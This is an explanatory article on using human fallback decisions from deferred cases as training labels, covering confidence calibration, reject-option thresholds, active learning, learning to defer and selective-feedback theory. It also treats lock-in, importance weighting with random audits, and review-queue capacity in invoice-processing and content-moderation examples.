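# Human fallback decisions as training data, and the feedback loops they create in deployed systems

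## How a fallback decision becomes a training label

Many automated systems leave some cases to people. A program that sorts invoices or flags abusive comments, for example, scores each of its answers and hands the case to a person when the score is too low. This handover is called a deferral, and the person's decision is a fallback decision. Operators often keep these decisions and train the next version of the system on them. A fallback decision stored as the correct answer for training is called a fallback label.

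The system's own scores determine which cases a person reviews, and so which cases end up in the training data. Retraining changes the scores, and the new scores determine which cases are labeled next. Under this condition, called selective feedback, the system receives the right answer only for the cases it deferred.

### One case through the loop

In a hypothetical accounts department, software files each incoming invoice under a cost category. For a pump invoice, the model's best guess is "repairs", with a score of 0.62. The system defers when the score is below the department's confidence threshold, which is 0.80, so the invoice goes into a review queue. A clerk later opens it with "repairs" already filled in, notices that the pump is a new machine and not a spare part, and changes the entry to "equipment". The software updates the accounts and also saves the invoice and the word "equipment"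 to a file. At the end of the month, somebody retrains the model, fitting it again, or further, on data that include the new fallback labels.

The following month, a similar invoice comes in from the same supplier. The retrained model gives "equipment" a score of 0.88 and files the invoice without a clerk seeing it. This is what the department wanted if the clerk was right about the first pump and the second is the same sort of purchase. But if the second invoice is for a repair, the department now has a confident error, which is a wrong automated decision that no person sees because it scored above the threshold. Somebody may also lower the threshold because the new model did well in a test, and that changes the queue a second time.

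Commercial software works this way too. In UiPath's *Using Data Labeling with human in the loop*, a manual page for an office-automation product, a prediction falls below a set threshold, a person gets a validation task, the reviewed output becomes training data, and a new training run starts. The page gives better performance and higher confidence on later predictions as the aims of retraining, but a model can become more confident without performing better.

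### What the score means

A confidence score is supposed to be the probability that the model's answer is right. In a neural-network classifier, the score is typically the largest value produced by the softmax function, which turns the network's raw outputs (one for each possible answer) into positive numbers that add up to one.

Scores are calibrated when each score equals the share of correct answers among the cases given that score. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, of which 80 should be correct. The networks it tested were often miscalibrated. An old five-layer network had an average confidence close to its accuracy, while a 110-layer network was more accurate on the same images but had an average confidence far above its accuracy. This happens partly because a network that already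 classifies nearly all its training examples correctly can still reduce the quantity that training minimises by pushing its scores on those examples closer to 1.

Temperature scaling corrects a model's confidence scores with little computation. It rescales the raw outputs by a single number, fitted on labelled cases held back from training, and doesn't change the model's answers. But it assumes that the held-back cases come from the same distribution as the cases the model will handle. If the only fresh labels in a fallback loop are fallback labels, every newly labelled case had a score below 0.80, so the operator has no recent data to check whether a score of 0.9 still means 90% correct. An old calibration set also becomes less reliable as the data changes. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites earlier tests in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when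 the data shifted.

An operator can ask a language model how confident it is in an answer, but the accuracy of these estimates varies a lot between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and computed the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Lower is better, and guessing at random among four options while stating 25% confidence scores 0.1875. The two best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, scored 0.103. Five models did worse than random guessing. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, gave nearly all its answers a confidence either near 25% or between 80% and 100%, and most of its bad score came from severe overconfidence on two of the four question types. A threshold of 0.80 would have let many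 of those wrong answers through. The questions are deliberately odd (one asks for the fifth word of a chapter of *Harry Potter*), so the ranking may not carry over to invoices. On more ordinary work, *Blind Spots* (2026) reports that every model tested on command-line computer tasks overestimated its chance of success beforehand, by 13 to 41 percentage points.

A model's estimate of its own accuracy can be close on average and still be far off for particular types of case. In *Act or Escalate*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) inferred the implicit estimates of eight language models from when they deferred. GPT-5-mini's estimate averaged 80%, against a true accuracy of 78%, but it ranged from 38 points too low on some loan applications to 27 points too high on some Wikipedia comments. A single threshold for both would send people loan applications that the model could have handled, while the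 model continued to misjudge comments without human review.

### Where the threshold comes from

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer, now called the reject option, dates back to at least the 1950s. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), Chow studied machines that read printed characters blurred by worn type or electrical noise. Chow assigned weights to the consequences of the machine's decisions and minimised the expected loss, or minimised the error rate for a given rejection rate. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), also by Chow, gave the optimum rejection rule and the tradeoff between errors and rejections.

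Suppose a wrong automated decision costs w and a deferral costs d, with d smaller than w. If the model acts on an answer that is right with probability p, the expected cost is (1 − p) × w, so acting costs less than deferring when p is greater than 1 − d/w. If an error costs four times as much as a deferral, the threshold is 0.75; if it costs five times as much, the threshold is 0.80. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that this threshold is the unique optimum when the model's scores are calibrated, and that the expected cost grows with any systematic bias in them. For example, if the scores are 10 percentage points too high and the threshold is 0.75, the model acts on every answer whose true probability of being right is above 0.65.

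Chow's rule only needs each estimated probability to fall on the same side of the threshold as the true one. With a threshold of 0.80, for example, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 0.88 or 0.96, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out. When the estimates put cases on the wrong side, the rule is no longer optimal, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) proposed a separate threshold for each class of answer instead.

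Other designers start from an error rate that they are willing to tolerate. *LoMASA* (2026), a sales assistant that prepares price quotes and has a human as its last stage, sets its thresholds this way. The two quantities to watch are coverage, the share of cases that the system decides itself, and risk, the share of those decisions that are wrong, as defined in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026). Measuring risk directly requires correct answers for cases above the threshold, but a fallback loop collects none for those cases. Chow's 1970 paper avoids this problem by deriving the optimum system's error rate directly from its reject function, but this requires knowing the true probabilities.

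The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes ambiguous cases from novel ones. In an ambiguous case, the model cannot recover the right answer from what it has, sometimes because the input lacks the deciding facts, in which case more training data of the same kind will not help. A novel case is unlike anything in the training set. A threshold on the model's own score is a tool for catching ambiguity, while designers usually catch novelty with a separate check that compares the new input with the training data. An invoice from an entirely new line of business might therefore score above the threshold. Meanwhile, the clerk's queue fills with invoices whose wording fits two categories, and labelling more of those may teach the model very little.

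### Active learning and learning to defer

Chow's formula treats a deferral purely as a cost. The idea that a person's answer on an uncertain case is worth having for training comes from active learning, in which the algorithm picks the examples that a person will label. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, called their version uncertainty sampling. The procedure fits a classifier to a few labelled examples, applies it to all the unlabelled ones, finds the handful on which it is least certain, has a person label those, and fits again. On newswire headlines they started from three examples of a category and ran 249 rounds of four labels each. The resulting 999 labels usually gave a classifier about as good as, or better than, one trained on all 319,463 headlines, and in some cases random selection needed 500 times as many labels to reach the same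 level. (The full set should not have lost to a subset of itself, and Lewis and Gale suspected a flaw in how their method selected words.)

That result is the best argument for training on fallback labels. The labels cover cases where the model is weak, and in a deployed system they take no extra work, because the clerk has to decide the invoice anyway. But two of Lewis and Gale's observations matter more in a deployed system than in the laboratory. When the three starting examples represented a category badly, the procedure took a considerable time to begin finding more examples of it. They also warned that measuring the classifier's quality would need new methods, since the labelled sample is not random. They could measure it only because they had a separate test set of 51,991 headlines with correct categories, which a live system that records only fallback labels does not have.

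Learning to defer, the third ancestor, takes into account the person's strengths and weaknesses. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that the reject option penalises every deferral equally, as though the person who takes over were equally reliable on every case. Their example is a model that detects melanoma poorly when the tumour lacks pigment. The reject option would send such cases to the doctor, but if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should decide. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, formulated this as two functions learned together, a classifier and a rejector. The best rejector defers a case when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as the classifier's.

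Mozannar and Sontag's method for learning that rule assumes that each training record contains the input, the true answer and the expert's decision. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) allows some of the advice available to experts to be missing during training, but still requires the true answer in every record. A fallback loop has the person's decision only for deferred cases, and it usually records that decision as the true answer, so the data can't show when the person was wrong. In the melanoma example, the weaker doctor's mistakes would enter the training data as true answers.

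### A label that also settles a case

A company that buys training labels can, if it is willing to pay, give annotators plenty of time, hide the model's guess from them and have several people label the same item. But a fallback label is a by-product of other work, and the clerk who produces it has a queue to clear and a supplier waiting for payment. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024), a survey of systems that combine people and models, notes that human time is usually the bottleneck in decision-making. The clerk often sees the model's suggestion too, because the task is to validate it, and accepting it may take a single click.

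The decision also has consequences for the person making it, which can make the label better or worse. A clerk who will have to answer for a wrong booking may take more care than an annotator paid by the item, but may also pick the category least likely to cause trouble, which the training file would record as correct. The clerk may also phone the supplier to find out more. Madras and colleagues explicitly assume that the person has information the model lacks, which is a good reason to defer, but the file stores the clerk's answer without the information from the call. Two invoices that look identical to the model can then have different correct labels, and retraining cannot reconcile them.

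### Ten thousand cases

A hypothetical example shows what ends up in the training file. Out of 10,000 cases, the system defers 2,000 to human reviewers, and the model's own guess is wrong on 600 of those. The system decides the other 8,000 itself and gets 400 wrong. For now, the example assumes that the reviewers are always right.

| | Cases | Model wrong | Error rate | Fallback labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
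| Deferred | 2,000 | 600 | 30% | 2,000 |
| Automated | 8,000 | 400 | 5% | 0 |
| All cases | 10,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 2,000 |

The model is wrong in 30% of the cases with stored labels, but in only 10% of the whole stream. Anyone who mistook the first figure for the second would overestimate the error rate threefold, though this at least errs on the side of caution. The 400 confident errors in the second row are a more serious problem. They make up 40% of all the model's mistakes, and none of them reach the training data. Affected customers or suppliers may complain about a few, but the loop has no step that would find them.

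Suppose the next 10,000 cases are much like these and the retrained system defers only 1,500. The model may have learned to handle 500 of the hard cases. Or its scores on them may have risen while its answers stayed as bad as before, in which case the mistakes among those 500 have moved from the first row to the second. The queue is 500 cases shorter either way, and we can't tell which happened from the labels on the remaining 1,500.

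The loop can go wrong by four routes:

- Deferral picks out the uncertain cases, so a model fitted to fallback labels learns from a skewed sample unless somebody reweights it.
- Confident errors produce no labels, and where they cover a whole kind of case the result can be lock-in, the state in which a wrong estimate stops the deferrals that would have corrected it.
- Reviewers who lean towards the suggestion on the screen, a tendency known as automation bias, hand the model its own guesses back as correct answers: if they accept 100 of the 600 wrong guesses, the file shows an error rate of 25% and contains 100 false labels.
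- Each retraining changes how many cases the reviewers get and of what kind, so their workload and their skill change too, and with them the quality of the next labels.

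## Theory of learning from deferred cases alone

Learning theorists model selective feedback as a sequence of rounds. In each round a case arrives, the system either answers it or defers, and it learns the correct answer only if it defers. *Online Selective Classification with Limited Feedback* (Gangrade, Kag and colleagues, 2021) gives two examples: a battery-powered sensor that can pass hard requests to a large model on a server, and security software that can recommend a human review when it can't decide whether to raise an alarm.

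Gangrade and colleagues count mistakes, meaning wrong automated answers, separately from deferrals. A system could avoid all mistakes by deferring everything, so they compare its deferrals with a benchmark. They start from a fixed list of candidate rules, each of which assigns every case either an answer or a deferral. The benchmark is the rule that defers least often among those that would have made no mistakes on the T cases. Excess deferrals are the number the system makes beyond the benchmark's total. This is a form of regret, which measures how much worse a system does than the best policy chosen with knowledge of the facts from the start.

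An earlier model by Corinna Cortes and colleagues assumes the opposite feedback, so the system learns the right answer only when it does not defer. Gangrade and colleagues think it is unclear what results for one model imply for the other. A theorem about "learning with abstention" may therefore not apply to a fallback loop.

### How lock-in happens

*Knows What It Knows* (Li, Littman and Walsh, 2008) describes an agent that repeatedly crosses a road network and has to find the cheapest of three routes. Each stretch of road has some combination of three features, and each feature has a cost. The agent knows which features a stretch has but not what they cost, and it learns the total for a stretch only by travelling it. If it starts with the middle route, it observes a cost of 13. These observations fit an estimate of 1 for every feature, which would make the top route cost 14, so the agent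 takes the middle route again. The true feature costs are 1, 2 and 0, and the top route costs 12. Further trips along the middle route also fit the wrong estimate, so the agent never switches.

The same thing can happen to a type of case in a fallback loop. Suppose an accounts department permanently stops reviewing a new type of invoice once the model has filed at least 4 of the first 5 correctly, and suppose the model's true accuracy on this type is 60%. The chance of exactly 4 right answers is 5 × 0.6^4 × 0.4 = 25.9%, and the chance of 5 is 0.6^5 = 7.8%. The model therefore has a 33.7% chance of passing, after which it misfiles 40% of these invoices with nobody checking. If the department keeps the same 80% threshold but waits for 20 reviews, so that the model needs 16 right answers, the chance drops to 5.1%. A model with 90% accuracy is also slightly more likely to pass the longer trial,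 at 96% compared with 92% for the short one.

These figures are optimistic because they assume a single trial. If the model fails, a department that retrains monthly will probably repeat the trial on fresh reviews until the model passes. If the true accuracy stays at 60%, the chance of passing at least once in a year of monthly attempts is over 99% for the 5-review trial and about 47% for the 20-review trial. An estimate that is too low leads to more deferrals, whose labels correct it, but one that is too high ends the deferrals, so no new labels correct it.

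Having people review a random sample of the cases that the system decided by itself would provide new evidence about whether those decisions are right. If the software files 1,000 of these invoices, each with a 60% chance of being right, and a clerk checks a random 20, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.6^20, or about 4 in 100,000.

### "Knows what it knows" learning

Li and colleagues avoid lock-in by letting the learner answer only when its data allow just one answer. In the road network, the agent can calculate the cost of some untravelled stretches because their features are sums or differences of the features of stretches it has already travelled. The top route contains a stretch whose cost the agent can't calculate from what it has seen, so it marks that cost as unknown and provisionally sets it to zero. This makes the route's estimated cost low enough for the agent to try it. With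 d features, such an agent takes a route other than the lowest-cost one at most d times.

The general framework is KWIK, short for "knows what it knows". For every case, the learner either gives an answer within a set margin ε of the truth or defers and observes the answer. One answer outside the margin makes the run a failure, and the probability of a failed run must stay below a set δ. The total number of deferrals must stay below a fixed limit, however many cases arrive and in whatever order.

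Their bar example shows how a learner can meet these conditions. A bar has ten regulars. One of them starts a fight whenever he is there, unless another, the peacemaker, is there too. The owner wants to predict fights without knowing who the two are. The learner begins with all 90 possible pairs. If every remaining pair implies the same outcome for tonight's crowd, it predicts that outcome. Otherwise it defers, sees what happens, and crosses out the pairs that implied the wrong outcome. Each deferral removes at least one pair, so the learner defers at most 89 times and never makes a mistake. Memorising the outcome for each possible crowd could take 1,024 deferrals.

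A learner that never guesses can need very many deferrals, though. Suppose the right answer is "yes" only when a particular subset of n possible conditions holds. A learner that may guess can find the rule with at most n + 1 mistakes, but a KWIK learner may need a number of deferrals that grows like 2^(n/2), which is about a million for 40 conditions. Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, study learners that may make some mistakes and some deferrals. But as Gangrade and colleagues point out, this relaxed version of KWIK requires the right answer after every case, and a fallback loop doesn't provide it for the automated ones.

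Noise also increases the number of deferrals needed. If the outcome is partly chance, each deferral gives only one draw. In Li and colleagues' analysis, estimating a probability within ε with confidence 1 − δ takes (1 / 2ε²) × ln(2/δ) draws. At 95% confidence, that is 185 draws for a margin of 10 percentage points and 738 for a margin of 5. A department that wanted to know the model's accuracy on one type of invoice to within 10 points would need 185 reviews of that type, far more than the 5 or 20 in the trials above.

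KWIK also assumes that the true rule is on the learner's list, and Li and colleagues leave the case where it isn't as an open problem. In a fallback loop, the system never becomes able to decide some cases, such as invoices that a clerk can settle only by phoning the supplier, and it should keep deferring them.

### The trade-off between mistakes and deferrals

Gangrade and colleagues allow for permanent deferral. Their algorithm starts with N candidate rules, one of which defers everything, and keeps a list of the rules with no observed mistakes. If every surviving rule would defer a case, the system defers it. Otherwise, with probability p, the system defers anyway, receives the right answer, and deletes every rule that would have given a wrong one. With probability 1 − p, it gives an answer from one of the surviving rules. The random deferrals serve the same purpose as random audits, except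 that the person decides the case before the system has acted on it.

With T = 10,000 cases and p = 1%, the coin causes about 100 deferrals. It also limits the damage from a bad rule, because each case that the rule would get wrong has a 1 in 100 chance of going to a person, and the rule survives for about 100 such cases on average. In general, setting p to T^(−μ) gives about T^μ mistakes and T^(1−μ) excess deferrals, and the designer can pick any μ above 0 and up to 1. At μ = 1/2 both are about the square root of T:

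| μ | Deferred at random | Mistakes (order of) | Excess deferrals (order of) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 10% | 10 | 1,000 |
| 1/2 | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 3/4 | 0.1% | 1,000 | 10 |

The table leaves out large constants. The proven limit on mistakes is 9N × ln(2N/δ) / p. With two candidate rules, p = 1% and 95% confidence, the limit is about 7,900 mistakes in 10,000 cases, which is hardly a guarantee. (The limit on excess deferrals is much tighter, at about 134.) With 100 million cases and p = 0.01%, the limit on mistakes is about 790,000, or 0.8% of cases. So the theorem describes how the numbers grow over a long run, but it doesn't give an operator a forecast for next month.

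No algorithm can avoid the trade-off between excess deferrals and mistakes. The proof in Gangrade and colleagues uses a single kind of case and two possible worlds. In world A, the model's answer is always right, so the best rule automates everything and every deferral is an excess one. In world B, the answer is wrong 0.5% of the time, so the only rule without mistakes is to defer everything. Suppose a system would defer 100 of 10,000 cases in world A. In world B, there is a 61% chance (0.995^100) that those 100 labels would all agree with the model. The system would then behave exactly as in world A, automating the other 9,900 cases and getting about 50 of them wrong. Its expected number of mistakes in world B is therefore at least 30. (The theorem's general formula gives 18 because it rounds down along the way.) If the system defers only 10 cases in world A, and the error rate in world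 B is 5%, the same calculation gives about 300 mistakes. Reducing deferrals to a tenth thus raises the minimum expected number of mistakes tenfold, and the product of deferrals and mistakes has to grow at least in proportion to T.

However, the benchmark allows no errors. A department that considers an error five times as bad as a deferral would gladly automate a kind of case with 99.5% accuracy, but the theory counts every resulting error against it. Gangrade and colleagues leave for later work a benchmark that permits some errors, though they needed one for their own experiments. They ran a variant of the algorithm with 600 candidate rules on a standard set of small photographs and on readings from gas sensors. Every rule made some mistakes, so they deleted a rule only when its observed mistakes exceeded a small tolerance. Over 500 rounds, the system's combinations of mistakes and deferrals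 came close to the best that the same rules could have achieved if every answer had been known.

### Fewer deferrals when the categories have clean boundaries

World B is possible only because cases that look identical to the system can have different right answers. If such cases always have the same answer, a system can defer far less often. In *Minimizing Human Intervention in Online Classification*, Réveillard, Proutiere and colleagues (2026) study a support system that starts with no labels. It turns each query into an embedding, a list of d numbers, and then either asks an expert or guesses without learning whether it was right. They assume that the queries are independent draws from one fixed distribution, that each of the N categories occupies a convex region (one without dents or holes), and that the expert is always right.

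With d = 1, the method is simple enough to do by hand. Imagine that the right category depends only on an invoice's amount, with repairs up to €500 and equipment above it, and that the software doesn't know where the boundary is. For each category it stores the lowest and highest amounts that a clerk has labelled. It files an invoice itself only if the amount falls between those two, which can't go wrong, and otherwise it defers. A deferral therefore happens only when an invoice sets a new record for its category. Among t invoices in random order, the chance that the latest one is the highest or the lowest is 2/t, and these chances add up very slowly. Réveillard and colleagues prove that the expected number of deferrals is at most 2N × ln(T + 1), which for two categories and 10,000 invoices is about 37, with no mistakes. They also prove that no method can do better than growth in proportion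 to log T. (For the same two categories and 10,000 invoices, their lower limit works out at less than a tenth of one deferral, so the two results agree on the growth rate and on little else.)

With more dimensions, the software answers by itself only inside the convex hull of a category's labelled points, the smallest convex region that contains them all. The number of deferrals then grows like (log T)^d, where d is the number of dimensions, and the hulls fill a useful part of the space only when T is exponentially large in d. The text embeddings in the paper's experiments have between 784 and 4,096 dimensions. Even e^784 has 341 digits, so this guarantee is of no practical use for ordinary text.

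For shorter runs, Réveillard and colleagues offer a different method. The system defers every query until it has a good estimate of each category's centre, then always picks the category with the nearest centre and never defers again. If the categories are equally common and form well-separated clusters, the total cost is proportional to N log N. On Quora questions sorted into 1,103 groups, the cost instead grew roughly in proportion to the number of questions. A third method, which guesses when a query is much nearer to one category's hull than to any other, performed best. It can make confident errors, and they have not proved a limit on how many.

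The good results require invoices to arrive at random. If an adversary who knows the labelled amounts places each new invoice in the middle of the remaining gap between the categories, any method either defers nearly every time or makes errors at a constant rate. Gangrade and colleagues can allow for an adversary because they compare the system with a finite list of rules that may themselves defer, while Réveillard and colleagues compare it with an oracle that knows every answer.

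### Weighting the labels

An operator who knows each case's chance of review can correct for the skew in the labels by counting each reviewed case 1 / (probability of review) times. A reviewed case that had a 2% chance of review counts 50 times, once for itself and 49 times for similar cases that nobody reviewed.

Take the earlier example of 10,000 cases, in which the system deferred 2,000 and got 400 of the other 8,000 wrong. The operator now adds a 2% random audit of the automated cases. That gives 160 more labels, of which about 8 should show an error:

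| | Cases | Labels | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred | 2,000 | 2,000 | 600 | 1 | 600 |
| Automated | 8,000 | 160 | 8 | 50 | 400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,160 | 608 | | 1,000 |

Without weights, the pool's error rate is 608 / 2,160, or 28%. With weights, it is 1,000 / 10,000, which is the true 10%. The weighted estimate is correct on average, but a single estimate can be off. *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes that the weights add variance, and here each audited error adds 50 to the estimated number of errors. An audit that found 5 errors would put the overall rate at 8.5%, and one that found 11 would put it at 11.5%.

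Weighting fails completely if confident cases have no chance of review, because the weight would be 1 / 0 and there are no labels to apply it to. *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning* (Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth, 2021) shows that the estimate then falls short of the true error rate by exactly the contribution of the cases that could never be picked. Without the audit, the 400 confident errors contribute 4 percentage points, so the weighted estimate is 6%. The fallback labels would look the same if the system had made 4,000 confident errors, or none. A random audit that excludes some cases, such as invoices from one trusted supplier, leaves a smaller gap of the same kind.

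The simple weight works for a stream in which each case has its own known chance of review. It is not quite right when somebody draws cases one after another from a fixed backlog, since a case that already has a label can't come up again. Farquhar and colleagues derive weights for that situation. For a backlog of N cases and M planned labels, the case picked at step m with probability q gets the weight

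1 + (N − M) / (N − m) × (1 / ((N − m + 1) × q) − 1).

Suppose a clerk will label 10 invoices out of 100. A uniform draw would give each invoice a 1% chance of being picked first. If the invoice picked first instead had a 5% chance because the model was unsure about it, its weight is 0.27. If it had a 0.5% chance, its weight is 1.91. When the draw is uniform, or when the clerk labels the whole backlog, every weight is exactly 1. Methods that always pick the most uncertain case can be adapted by having the clerk, with some small probability, label a case picked uniformly at random instead.

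The weighted estimate can be less noisy than the plain average if the selection method favours the cases with the largest errors, because those cases then get small weights. In a fallback loop, this holds for ordinary mistakes among the deferred cases but not for confident errors, which combine a large error with a weight of 50. The estimate is therefore noisiest for the errors an operator most needs to measure.

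### When weighting harms a flexible model

An operator can also use the weights in training, so that the model fits the whole stream and not just the cases that were hard for it. Farquhar and colleagues tested this on two very different models. When they fitted a straight line to data that did not lie on one, the weights helped a lot. No straight line fits such data everywhere, and without weights the line is pulled towards the unusual points that the selection method favours. When they trained a neural network with about 80,000 parameters to read handwritten digits, the weights made its test loss and accuracy slightly worse. They repeated the test with pictures of clothing, with another type of network and with a more balanced set of digits, and the weights either made no difference or did slight harm.

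They attribute this to a second bias. A flexible network fits its training examples better than new ones, so its training error looks too low. Selecting hard cases makes the error look too high. In the digit experiments these two biases were about the same size and partly cancelled, so removing the selection bias left the overfitting bias uncorrected. The straight line hardly overfitted, so removing the selection bias only helped.

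Later work confirms the harm but casts doubt on the explanation. Murray, Allingham and colleagues (2021), in *Addressing Bias in Active Learning with Depth Uncertainty Networks... or Not*, used a type of network that overfits very little. If Farquhar and colleagues were right, the weights should have helped this network, but they did not. Murray and colleagues propose that both sets of results come from the balance between bias and variance: weights that remove a systematic error can also make the fitted model depend more on which cases happened to be picked. *Dependency-aware Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Active Learning* (2025) again found that the weights lowered a network's accuracy on handwritten digits, while its own correction, which works on the training objective in a different way, raised it. All these tests used small images, and it's not obvious how far the results carry over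 to a large language model that a company fine-tunes on a few thousand fallback labels.

The case for auditing still holds, because a fallback loop without an audit has no examples from above the threshold, with or without weights. In the experiments of Farquhar and colleagues, every image had some chance of selection, so even the unweighted training set could contain examples from anywhere. Overfitting to the new labels is no longer an issue when measuring a model that is already trained, so Farquhar and colleagues recommend using the weights for this purpose in nearly all cases. An operator could reasonably train a network on the unweighted pool of 2,160 labels and still use the weights to report its error rate.

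### The assumption that the person is right

Nearly all of these results treat the person's answer as the truth. KWIK permits noise, but only noise that averages out over many reviews. If a clerk makes the same mistake every time, or tends to accept the model's suggestion, the estimate will settle on the wrong value no matter how many cases the system defers.

When the proof that a method makes no mistakes assumes noise-free labels, a single human error can lock in misclassifications permanently. In the invoice example with the €500 boundary, suppose that the highest repair so far was €480 and the lowest equipment purchase was €900. The software defers on an invoice for an €800 pump, and the clerk mistakenly files it under repairs. The software now treats everything between €480 and €800 as a known repair. It will misfile every equipment invoice from €500 to €800 without deferring, so the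 clerk will have no chance to correct the error.

The algorithm of Gangrade and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it deletes a rule after one contradiction. If reviewers get 1% of their labels wrong, 100 reviews have a 63% chance of containing at least one wrong label, and a wrong label on a case that the best rule would have automated correctly removes that rule permanently. The tolerance in their experiments would reduce this risk, since at a tolerated error rate of 1%, a rule survives two contradictions in 100 reviews. In their gas-sensor test, the "right answer" after a deferral was the output of a larger model that read all 16 sensors instead of 8, so the system could at best learn to copy that model, including its errors.

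Weights also magnify reviewers' errors. If the reviewer of the 160 audited cases misses 2 of the 8 errors, the estimated number of confident errors falls from 400 to 300.

The proofs also assume that the person answers immediately and that every deferral has the same cost. Gangrade and colleagues list variable deferral costs among their open questions. In the accounts department, the hundredth deferral of the day has a higher cost than the first, because the clerk has less time for it and other invoices are waiting.

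## Theory and tests with a limited number of reviewers

Suppose the accounts software defers 100 invoices on each of the month's 20 working days, but the clerks can decide only 80 a day. By the end of the month, 400 invoices are waiting. If the clerks work in order of arrival, the backlog is everything the software deferred in the last four days, so the monthly retraining has no labels from that period. An invoice deferred now will wait five days.

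Each deferral produces one decision and one label, but it also lengthens the queue, which delays later decisions and their labels. The department could stop the backlog from growing by lowering its confidence threshold until the software defers only 80 invoices a day. The model would then decide another 400 invoices a month by itself, and the department would never get labels for them.

Theories of delayed feedback often assume that the delays are random and don't depend on what the learner does. In a review queue, the delays depend on which cases the system defers and the order in which it passes them to reviewers.

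### A model of content moderation

*Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models this problem mathematically for social media. It cites Facebook's figures for spring 2023, when the company had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or 4 million per reviewer.

In the model, at most one post arrives in each period. The software has only the post's type, which is the set of features it can extract, while a reviewer can see how harmful the post really is. Harm is measured per period and is positive if the platform should remove the post and negative if it should keep it. Each type has a lifetime, the number of periods in which people view a post of that type. The software decides whether to keep or remove each new post and whether to also defer it to the review queue. When a reviewer is free, the software decides which waiting post they get next.

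If text posts are equally likely to have a harm of +1 or −1, the average loss without a review is 0.5 per period, whether the posts are kept or removed. For a post with a lifetime of 10,000 periods, an immediate review therefore prevents an average loss of 5,000. If 95% of videos have a harm of +1 and the rest −1, software that removes all videos is wrong about 5% of them. For a video with a lifetime of 1,000 periods, an immediate review then prevents an average loss of only 0.05 × 1,000 = 50.

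### The trouble with fixed thresholds

*QUEST* (Makhijani, Gocmen and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook combines machine learning with thousands of reviewers, and uses queueing theory and simulation to study how to run such a system. Lykouris and Weng argue that this paper and a later one from Meta, Facebook's parent company, describe a practice that amounts to two fixed thresholds on a post's estimated harm. The software removes posts above the upper threshold, keeps those below the lower one and sends the rest to reviewers.

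One weakness is that the average harm of a type doesn't show how much a review would help. Suppose posts of one type have a harm of +0.1 or −0.1 with equal chance, and posts of another type have a harm of −1 in 80% of cases and +2 in 20%. The first type has an average of 0, so it looks borderline, but a review reduces expected harm by only 0.05 per period. The second has an average of −0.4, so the software might keep all such posts without review, although a review would reduce expected harm by 0.4 per period.

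Fixed thresholds also don't adjust to the length of the queue. When many borderline posts arrive at once, the queue overflows, and when few arrive, the software alone decides posts that reviewers had time to check. Lykouris and Weng give an example in which one post arrives every period and a reviewer finishes a review in half of the periods. If the system defers nothing, it has to guess on every post. If it defers everything, the queue grows by about one post every two periods, until posts wait longer than their lifetime and the reviews come too late to matter.

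Their own rule compares the benefit of a review with the length of the queue. The software defers a post if

β × r × ℓ ≥ the number of posts of the same type already waiting,

where r is the expected loss per period without a review, ℓ is the post's lifetime, and β is 1/√(K × ℓmax), with K the number of types and ℓmax the longest lifetime. For the texts and videos above, β is about 0.007. The software defers a new text post if no more than 35 are waiting, and a new video only if none is. The next free reviewer gets a post of the type with the largest product of queue length and review speed.

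Regret here is the average extra loss per period compared with a benchmark whose reviewers have the same total capacity but decide posts without delay. Lykouris and Weng prove that it is at most on the order of w × √(K × ℓmax) + K. The window w is the number of periods over which the benchmark can pool its reviewers' time, and it can be 1 when arrivals and staffing are steady. For the texts and videos the formula gives about 143, whereas the regret of both extremes can grow in proportion to the lifetime, which is 10,000 here. In some settings, no fixed deterministic rule can have a regret below √ℓmax/6, or about 17 in this example.

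They also simulated 500,000 periods in which the platform had 9 reviewers for 4,000 periods, then 2 for the next 1,000, and so on. Their rule's regret stayed close to zero. Five rules that ignored the queue did much worse, even one that adjusted its deferrals to the changing number of reviewers.

### Reviews that pay off later

The rule above requires knowing how harmful each type tends to be. If the software has to learn this from reviews, the usual method is optimism, which sets the estimated value of reviewing each type to the highest value consistent with the data. A type with few labels has a wide range of possible values, so it gets a high estimate and more deferrals, and the new labels narrow the range.

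Optimism fails when more urgent posts fill the queue. In another simulation, Lykouris and Weng let only text posts arrive for the first 5,000 periods and mixed in videos for the other 95,000. With no labels for videos, the software estimates their average harm as zero and keeps them all. Even under the most optimistic estimate, reviewing a video is worth 1 × 1,000, compared with 5,000 for a text post. The software defers a few videos, but the text queue is always longer, so the reviewers see only text posts for the whole run.

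The optimistic estimate counts only what a review saves on the reviewed post, but the label also improves decisions on later posts that nobody reviews. Removing all videos instead of keeping them would save 0.9 × 1,000 = 900 per video, or about 34 million for the roughly 38,000 videos in the run. By the paper's confidence formula, about 80 reviews are enough to establish that videos are harmful on average. If they displaced 80 reviews of text posts, the loss would be about 400,000.

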